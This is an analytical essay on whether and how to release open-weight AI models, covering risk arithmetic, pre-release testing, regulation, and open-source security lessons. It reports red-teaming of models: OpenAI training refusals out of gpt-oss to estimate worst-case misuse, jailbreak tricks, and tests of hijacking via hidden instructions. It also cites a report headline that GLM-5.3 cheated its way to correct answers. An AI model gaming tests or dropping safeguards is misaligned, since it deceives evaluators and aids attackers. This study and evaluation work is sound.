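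The result depends on p, which nobody has measured. It combines willingness with ability, and ability is scarce. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) describes an attacker's position by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can supply much of the knowledge and some of the skill, but not a laboratory, trustworthy accomplices or a year of uninterrupted time. If only one in ten of the people counted as dangerous could overcome these obstacles, p would fall to one in ten million, and the chance of at least one such person among a million users would fall from 63% to about 10%.

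People with the skill to carry out a biological attack may be less willing to do so, because someone who has spent ten years learning to grow viruses usually has a career to lose. Astral Codex Ten observes that most bioterrorists are bad at it, and that the median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero.

The critics' best reply is that ability does not stay fixed. A more capable model lets people succeed who would previously have failed, so the release itself can raise p. If it made ten times as many willing people able to succeed, the chance in the original example would rise from 63% to nearly 100%. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that relatively few people had the talent and computing power to run and modify the best models, but expected that number to grow. They estimated that Llama 2's largest version had cost between 1.7 and 3.4 million dollars to train, while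 anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about four dollars an hour, and an attacker might need only a few good answers.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. One engineer may download the same model fifty times, while a single copy on a rented server may serve thousands of people. Some dangerous users could also have done the same harm with a search engine or an older model, so that harm is not due to the new release.

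The same calculation applies to closed models. If a closed model has a hundred million users, the same one-in-a-million share makes about 100 of them dangerous. If the host stops 99% of those, one remains on average, and the chance of at least one is again 63%. A closed developer with many users therefore needs very good safeguards to be safer than an open developer with few. However, the closed developer can improve its safeguards after the first bad case.

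Astral Codex Ten argues for waiting because competent attackers are scarce. AI will presumably make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so there should be a small disaster first, and governments will respond to it. The post admits that attacks may be too rare and progress too fast for such a warning to come in time. Also, although a government can stop further releases after the first attack, the weights that made the attack possible will already be on thousands of disks.

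### The most optimistic developer decides

Several developers have models near the frontier, and any of them can publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that bad decisions are more likely when any member of a group can act alone, even if everyone means well. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s. The others' restraint made no difference once Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, had a dozen or two sent from England in 1859.

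In their model, each developer estimates the value of a release to the world, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Take a harmful release with a true value of −1, on a scale where the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Any one developer has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If N developers could each go ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

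1 − 0.84^N,

or about 50% for four developers and 82% for ten. None of them needs to be reckless or unusually biased. The decision simply falls to whoever has the highest estimate, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They could pool their evidence, take a vote, or each act only if the expected benefit exceeds a higher threshold. Under the paper's assumptions, four developers who cannot consult one another should each release only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. Collective restraint has a precedent in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers together.

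The model fits AI releases imperfectly. Companies do not act purely for the common good, and their errors are not independent, since they read the same research and run many of the same tests. They are also deciding about separate releases, and once Moonshot had published K3, another company's release of a similar model would have added much less risk. But Moonshot's decision still illustrates the central point, because people could download a model not far behind Claude even if Anthropic kept Claude's weights private indefinitely.

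*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, objects that the historical record does not support a general rule of deferring to others. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded much of this. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong, and many scientific advances began with someone whom the authorities wanted to stop. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember the successful mavericks better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies were so deferential that they benefited from more independent action. Neither suggestion shows whether AI developers today are too bold or too timid.

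The same mathematics can justify release. If every developer or regulator holds a veto, the most pessimistic one decides the outcome, and beneficial releases are blocked too often. The table applies the model to five decision-makers, with a true value of −1 for the harmful release and +1 for the beneficial one.

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful release goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial release fails |
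|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can release | 58% | Nearly 0% |
| Any one of five can veto | Nearly 0% | 58% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |

A majority vote does best on these assumptions, but American and Chinese developers have no shared body in which to hold one. National laws leave the same problem between governments, because the government most optimistic about open weights will allow what the others forbid. Within one country, the opposite problem can arise if a release needs separate approval from a safety institute, a cyber agency and a health ministry, because a single mistaken refusal would block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can stop a resolution that all the others support.

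## The case for deciding each release by test

Some people would neither publish nor withhold weights by default, because models differ too much. Open release works the same way for GPT-2 as for a model that could coach a novice through making a virus, but only the second would be dangerous. These people want someone to measure what each model would let its users do that they cannot already do, and to use the result to decide whether to release the weights.

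Özcan and colleagues take roughly this position when they ask for openness in advanced AI "where risks can be responsibly managed", and so does Amodei, who wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model. But people disagree about what to compare the model with, how large an increase in risk to accept, who should run the test, and what to do if the result is unclear.

### Marginal risk

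Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks of some kind each year and would carry out 103 after a certain model came out. The absolute risk after the release is 103 attacks a year, but the marginal risk is three. If defenders used the same model to stop five of those attacks, the total would fall to 98 and the marginal risk would be −2. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found a high-level consensus that people should judge openness in this way, by whether a release increases or decreases a given risk relative to the alternatives.

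The idea explains why people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the danger. An open model can give accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic, and anyone can find the same information online. Someone who mentions only the first fact will make the model sound much more dangerous than someone who mentions both.

The result of a test depends heavily on the baseline. A tester could compare a release with search engines alone, with the open-weight models people have already downloaded, or with hosted access to the same model. The last comparison is the most relevant to a developer that has decided to offer the model and is choosing how. It requires an honest estimate of how well the host's safeguards work, since users can get around those too.

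### Six steps, applied to software flaws

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk, adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats. The 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profits, but a few worked for organisations with a stake in openness, such as Meta and Hugging Face. One of the threats they analysed was the automated search for software flaws.

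The first step is to identify the threat and the people behind it. Here, anyone from a lone hacker to a state might use a model to find flaws that let them break into computers. The second step is to ask how great the danger would be without open models. It was already considerable, because attackers have long had free kits such as Metasploit and fuzzing tools, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. Attackers also need to find only one flaw that defenders have failed to fix.

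The third step is to list the defences that already exist. Companies layer their defences so a flaw in one does not expose everything behind it. They run the same search tools on their own software before attackers do, and they pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues ask what open models add only in the fourth step. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software vulnerabilities. They also doubted that keeping models closed would help much, since a security engineer and an attacker may send the host the same request.

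The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. The last step is to state the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. On those assumptions, they judged the marginal risk low.

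The last assumption is the doubtful one. A judgement about the open models of early 2024 is weak evidence about models that are far better at programming, so somebody would have to repeat the fourth and fifth steps for each generation. The procedure at least shows which answers are out of date.

The test can also give opposite results for different threats. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk and that good defences were hard to find. A single verdict on all open models would therefore have been wrong about one of the threats.

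They then checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies did not show, on their own, that open models had increased the risk to society, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues did not claim that their procedure was a complete rule for releasing models. It has no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It also covers only threats that somebody has thought of.

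### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Kapoor and colleagues relied on published evidence, but a developer can also produce new evidence about its own model before release, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models usually estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker can train the refusals away, so the released version's refusal rate is a poor measure of the worst harm the model could cause.

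The OpenAI researchers therefore took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss but could train it a good deal further. They made one version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI released none of these versions.

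The researchers compared these versions with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below High too.

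| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that papers often leave out | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
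| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed, using unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than its competitors |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Knowledge of pathogens and laboratory work | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

The fine-tuned model was good at answering written questions about biology. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

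The extra training improved the model's cybersecurity performance very little. The researchers used puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional puzzles, the trained version did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. The researchers also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. Every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

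The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, gave up on promising approaches, and had trouble using its tools, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. Repeated attempts might make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of the professional puzzles with 367 attempts at each. A wealthy attacker could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

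OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after this training. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

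The researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss. This shortcut led them to underestimate what an attacker could do with those models, so they probably erred on the side of caution by overestimating how much gpt-oss added.

The comparison with o3 is harder to defend as a measure of marginal risk. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. The public never had access to the non-refusing version, so if o3's safeguards stopped most attackers, an open model of nearly the same ability would give them a capability they did not already have. The comparison with open-weight models is therefore more informative, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of those in biology. "Small but probably not zero" is a fair description of the added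 risk, and close to what Wallace and colleagues concluded.

OpenAI also chose the threats, set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. SecureBio's involvement helps, but OpenAI was still judging its own model while planning to launch it.

### How other developers test

Few developers have tried anything as thorough. In May 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers had evaluated the open-weight models they released from 2025 to April 2026. It argues that existing evaluations mostly suit closed models and miss risks that come with public weights. The researchers proposed criteria for evaluating open models and checked 37 model families. Only one met all four criteria they applied, and most met none.

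The review shows that the policy of deciding each release by test hardly existed in 2025 and early 2026. Most developers published their models without the evidence needed for such a decision. The review measured testing practice, so it does not imply that 36 families were dangerous.

Part of the difficulty is the amount of work, because a tester of an open model has to consider modified versions as well as the original. Casper and colleagues point out that simulating these modifications takes a lot of computing power and that Hugging Face already hosts more models than it can reliably check against its own rules. Nobody could test all of them as thoroughly as gpt-oss was tested.

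Tse and colleagues deal with this by scaling the testing to the model's capability. Models well below the closed frontier get a simplified evaluation, models level with it get a standard set of tests, and models that surpass it get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. The developer then places the model in one of three zones. It publishes the weights of a green-zone model, provided the risk is acceptable even with the safeguards removed. It restricts access to a yellow-zone model or releases it in stages, and it suspends the release of a red-zone model.

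Supporters of testing each release also want a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. The publisher of an open model has to assume that someone skilled and well funded will bring out its full capabilities and share the result with people who have no skill. A developer should test again after any major change to the model, its training data or its tools.

Z.ai, which helped write the framework, took a similar approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners evaluate the model first. It then offered broader hosted access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

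The zones are less exact than they look. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" based on how people will use the model, who might abuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer that badly wants to publish will find it easy to choose green. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release, which would reduce both problems.

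### Small increases that add up

A test of marginal risk compares a model with what is already available, and every release adds to that baseline. Tse and colleagues cite a warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large increase, even when each looks acceptable on its own.

Suppose a regulator approves any release that raises the risk of some disaster by no more than 5%. If every release raises it by exactly that much, then after n releases the risk is 1.05^n times what it was at the start. Ten releases give

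1.05^10 ≈ 1.63,

an increase of 63%. After 20 releases the risk is about 2.65 times the original. Every developer has obeyed the rule, and the regulator has never faced a decision that looked important.

Wallace and colleagues saw this weakness in their own approach and warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or even Critical levels of danger without a clear jump at any single release. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

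The regulator could instead measure every release against the risk on a fixed date and allow a total increase of, say, 20%. Three releases that each raise the risk by 5% would be allowed, since together they raise it by about 16%. A fourth would bring the increase to about 22%, so the regulator would have to refuse it, even though it also raises the risk by only 5%. Developers would have a strong reason to rush to be among the first three, which a safety rule should not encourage.

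Another option is an absolute limit, under which nobody may publish a model that reaches High, whatever else is on the market. This stops the slow rise in risk, but if a foreign developer has already published such a model, refusing permission for a second one deprives its would-be users of considerable benefits while protecting the public very little.

The 63% figure depends on every release adding risk. An attacker who has one of ten equally capable models gains little from the other nine. The risk can also fall between releases as people fix software flaws or DNA suppliers start screening orders. The objection is most convincing when each model is slightly more capable than the last and defences stay much the same. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the total risk has grown enough to justify a different threshold. This is sensible, but it leaves each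 developer to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

### The burden of proof

Other critics think testing could easily become too strict. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce in a less burdensome way, and only on evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence. On this view, a risk estimate includes how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much anyone knows about either, so an alarming estimate based mostly on guesswork should carry little weight.

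The essay cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, whose experts disagreed widely about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI and found the real-world effect of AI on biological attacks unclear. It also notes that others besides a model's developer can prevent harm, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control the materials for a weapon.

AI Frontiers also describes a downside of caution. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before its more capable closed model, GPT-5, and Meta, once the best-known advocate of open frontier models, began to cite safety as a reason for holding back its most capable ones. If keeping the best models closed becomes the norm, users and businesses will have to rent them from a handful of companies.

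The disagreement over the burden of proof matters most when a test gives no clear answer. If a model would bring its users a billion dollars in benefits a year, delaying its release by six months for more testing costs 500 million dollars. The testing is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing a disaster that would cost 100 billion. But nobody may be able to tell whether that chance is 0.05% or 5%. People who accept the same arithmetic will then release the model if they put the burden of proof on the critics, and wait if they put it on the developer.

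Developers have reason to wait because they cannot undo a release, but can still publish withheld weights next year. AI Frontiers would answer that waiting also does lasting damage if customers come to depend on a few closed providers in the meantime.

The burden of proof would be hard for either supporters or opponents of open release to meet. Much of the solid evidence of harm will come from models that are already public, when it is too late to withhold them. And no test can prove that a model has no dangerous use, because testers can only try the uses they think of.

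The essay compares frontier models to groceries and electricity, and points out that nobody would accept limits on those without compelling evidence of harm. But most people accept that a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. The two sides disagree, roughly, about whether a frontier model is more like electricity or more like a medicine, so the essay's comparisons do not settle the matter either.

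In practice the two positions are closer than this suggests. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes, and document why they decided to publish. Many supporters of testing would be pleased to get that much. The difference is that the essay would let the developer release the model after an inconclusive result.

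### Who requires the tests

Governments have moved towards testing, but their rules on open weights differ greatly. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the federal government define which models need testing before their weights become widely available, and publish the results as far as possible. Congress did not enact a general duty to test.

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first binding attempt to manage AI risk without stifling innovation. The Act excuses developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some of the paperwork. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training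 took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect its systems from intruders, just as the developer of a closed model must.

This is fairly close to the position of people who want to decide each release by test, because the stricter duties depend on what a model might do rather than on whether its weights are public. But training computation is a crude first filter, because a developer can make a smaller model surprisingly capable, and a large one may be harmless. The licence also matters, since the commercial conditions in Kimi K3's licence might disqualify it from the exemption even if the model posed no systemic risk.

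According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice also gives people who modify someone else's model the duties of a provider if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This should make companies more careful when they fine-tune open models, though criminals who remove safeguards are unlikely to comply.

California has gone further than the US federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, to summarise those assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Publishing weights counts as a release. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, so a smaller company could publish a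 very capable model with much less scrutiny. The law does not allow California to block a release, whatever the assessment shows.

The federal review is voluntary and seems to leave out open models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that allows the government access to certain models during the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing them, which it does not plan to publish. The public details come from people who described the framework to American news organisations. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of their account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, developers would submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. American open-weight models would be exempt at first, though the government might include them if they make a major advance.

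In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects to the exemption for open models. The exemption appears to cover the Chinese models that many American startups use, as well as models from American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI. It makes little sense for safety, because nobody can recall an open model, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The best argument for the exemption is that closed models are usually the first to develop dangerous abilities, so a government with few testers should begin with them, but this argument weakens as open models catch up.

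In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a tougher federal bill, according to a Reuters report described in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53.

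The main negotiators were the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. They had not agreed on who should run the tests or how much power the government should have, and by 14 September they had published no text. Earlier bills in Congress went further on open weights. AI Frontiers describes bipartisan proposals that would have licensed only low-risk frontier models for open release and made it a crime to upload or download the others.

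The power to block releases would affect open and closed developers differently even if the law treated them alike. A closed developer can respond to a bad test result by adding filters or limiting who may use the model. An open developer has to change the model itself or keep the weights private. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules which penalise open models would favour closed ones at home and leave the lead in open models to other countries. The warning is reasonable, but rules that treat developers equally can still lead to different decisions for open and closed releases. If a model is dangerous only when nobody can monitor its users, a good test should allow hosted access but forbid releasing the weights.

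In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a way for testing to lead to more open releases. American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The institute would have Congress grant this protection on the condition that companies using it release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

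The institute mainly wants American models to compete with Chinese ones. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. The institute thinks businesses hesitate to build on American open models because they don't know when, or whether, the next one will come out.

Most other proposals give a developer reasons to withhold a model but none to publish a safe one, and this proposal addresses that gap. Its weakness is that the schedule conflicts with the test, because a company that must release a model by a deadline will want an evaluator it can rely on to approve the model in time. The institute also concedes that the released models must be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not so valuable that releasing them threatens the companies' own business. It believes that such models exist, but only within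 a narrow range.

The choice of test would matter a great deal. The institute cites a 2025 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. An evaluator could easily base a pass mark on this compliance rate. But Wallace and colleagues trained nearly all the refusals out of gpt-oss, so a low rate would be reassuring only about attackers who don't retrain the model.

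## Does outside review find faults, and are they fixed?

The case for open release depends on outsiders finding faults the developer missed and on someone then fixing them. Even after decades of open-source software, the evidence that this happens is mixed. Open-weight models have a much shorter record, but so far outsiders have found faults in them far more often than they have got anyone to fix them.

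### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

OpenSSL is a free code library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The new code didn't check whether the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back the letter followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or the server's private encryption key.

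The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's code, which anyone could read, for just over two years before it became public on 7 April 2014. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable. Hardly anyone had been reading the code. OpenSSL had one full-time developer, and its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies relied on the software.

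Two outside teams eventually found the Heartbleed flaw at about the same time. Neel Mehta of Google was reading the OpenSSL code line by line. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, were improving a tool that sends unusual messages to a program and examines the replies. Mehta needed the source code, but the Codenomicon team could probably have found the flaw in a closed program. The discovery was therefore a late and only partial success for open code.

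The xz backdoor of 2024 was deliberate. XZ Utils is a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux, and for years one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, looked after it almost alone. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, pressed him to accept more help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that would have let anyone holding a certain key run commands on a large number of servers.

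Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no role in XZ Utils, a compression tool, noticed that remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer. He traced the delay to the tool, worked out that someone had tampered with it, and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first release containing the backdoor. Linux distributors went back to older versions before the backdoor had reached most business systems.

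Because the project was open, an outsider could plant the backdoor and Freund, another outsider, could find it. He could trace the problem because he could inspect the files, although the attacker had hidden parts of the backdoor in test data and in a build script that was missing from the public repository. But he first suspected a problem because the program was running slowly, and he might never have looked if the backdoor had run faster.

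### Studies of open and closed software

In *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software*, Guido Schryen (2009) compared the published vulnerabilities of eight open-source and nine closed-source packages, all widely used, and found no significant difference in their severity. In a companion study, he found that patching speed depended on the vendor's policy rather than on whether its code was open. Counts of published vulnerabilities are hard to interpret, since a low count can mean either that the code is secure or that nobody has looked for flaws.

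Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams (2009) tested Raymond's claim about eyeballs more directly in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*. They counted how many developers had changed each file in the Linux kernel from one version of Red Hat's operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as the rest. This suggests that having many contributors does not guarantee safety. It does not prove that extra developers cause vulnerabilities, because the files that many people work on tend to be large, complicated and attractive to people hunting for flaws.

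The result is less worrying for AI models than it looks, because everyone in the study had changed the code and so could have added faults as well as removed them. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and tests it cannot add faults to Z.ai's published version.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined whether code gets safer with age, using 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for careful auditing, over seven and a half years. People reported old vulnerabilities less often over time, as they should if review works. But 62% of the vulnerabilities found had been there since the first version in the study, and these had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so review at that pace would find many of its faults after most honest users had moved on.

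All three studies are old, and AI systems that search code may have sped up the discovery of flaws since then. The studies are still evidence against the idea that publishing something is enough to get it reviewed.

### What carries over to weights

Freund noticed that a program was behaving oddly, then traced the behaviour to the files that caused it. A reviewer of an open-weight model can notice odd behaviour just as easily, but tracing it to its cause is much harder, because nobody can read the weights line by line.

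Investigators of the xz backdoor could also review everything else Jia Tan had contributed. The equivalent for a model would be searching its training data, which developers usually withhold. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, warn that outsiders have no guarantee that the training process was sound, and that a developer may have added fine-tuning for unexplained reasons.

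People also agree less about what counts as a fault in a model than in ordinary software. A server that leaks passwords is clearly faulty, but a model that writes attack code on request may be harmful or useful depending on who is asking, and its developer may have wanted it to help security professionals. An outsider who reports this behaviour may therefore be telling the developer something it already knows and does not intend to change.

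### From discovery to repair

Mehta's team told OpenSSL about Heartbleed privately on 1 April 2014, and OpenSSL released a corrected version six days later. The fix added a few lines to check the stated length of the message. The table compares this process with the one that would be needed to fix a fault in an open-weight model.

| Stage | Software library | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | A reviewer reads the code or sees odd behaviour | A reviewer sees odd behaviour |
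| Finding the cause | The reviewer can usually point to particular lines | The reviewer can usually only guess which training was responsible |
| Reporting it | Maintainers can prepare a fix before the public hears of the fault | The developer can prepare a new version, but the faulty one stays on users' disks |
| Making the fix | Anyone can propose a few lines of code | Someone has to train the model further |
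| Checking the fix | Reviewers read the change and run tests | Reviewers run the tests again, including those for other behaviour that the training may have altered |
| Delivering it | Distributors send out a small update, which many machines install automatically | The developer posts new weights, and each user decides whether to download them |
| Modified copies | Products that contain the library have to update it | Each fine-tuned or compressed version needs its own repair |
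| Who keeps the old version | People who are careless or cannot update | The same people, and anyone who wants the fault |

Some operators still had not fixed Heartbleed weeks after it was announced. Durumeric and colleagues contacted the people responsible for about 150,000 vulnerable machines and found that this raised the rate of patching by nearly 50%. A published fix evidently does not reach everyone, but most people who hear about it want to apply it.

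With models, it is harder to get a fix even to users who want it. Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3* lists about 410,000 downloads in a month, along with three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which other people have compressed to run on cheaper hardware. If Z.ai posted a corrected model, all 40 versions would still have the fault until someone remade them. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 with more training, so a fault in the base could easily pass from one release to the next.

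Users can protect themselves without waiting for the developer. In guidance described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia concede that retraining and redistributing weights may lag behind new threats. They advise companies to surround an open-weight model with controls they can update quickly, such as input and output filters. A company could add such a filter in an afternoon, but it would protect only that company.

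How well repair works depends largely on whom the fault harms. Heartbleed endangered whoever ran the faulty version, along with their customers, so they had every reason to replace it. Users would have the same reason to replace a model that leaks their passwords or tells a doctor the wrong dose. But a model that helps with burglary harms people other than its user, so a burglar will keep it, and publishing a better version does almost nothing about the copies burglars use.

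### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Within nine days, two outside security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had separately reported that it matched leading American models on tests of investigating attacks and finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry also suspected that Z.ai had distilled the model from American ones. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

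The most thorough public review is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's benchmark results. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

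CAISI then sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used well-known tricks to get around refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without saying the purpose was criminal, it never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison.

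None of the 31 publicly known hijacking methods that CAISI tried worked on the model. Hijacking means tricking a model into following an attacker's instructions hidden in, say, an email. Z.ai had published no results on hijacking or refusals, so users had evidence on both only because outsiders supplied it.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, reported a starker result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The two reviews are consistent if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request openly states bad intentions, which SaferAI's tasks may not have done. A reviewer using only one of the two sets of questions would have described the model as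 either fairly cautious or not cautious at all. This is a small example of the benefit of having several reviewers who work differently.

Z.ai did not answer journalists' questions about SaferAI's findings, and it had published no safety framework for the model.

### GLM-5.3 and the missing refusals

The next release was a good opportunity to fix the fault. CAISI had published its report on 17 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to strengthen its safety controls in the two weeks before it released the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On the download page, Z.ai admits that the model's hacking ability developed faster than it expected.

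The security company Irregular tested the version that Z.ai eventually released, using 13 simulated attacks on computer networks, each based partly on real incidents and requiring many steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had completed none of the scenarios in the same suite, usually because it started well but failed to follow through. GLM-5.3 was therefore considerably better at attacks and apparently no more reluctant to carry them out.

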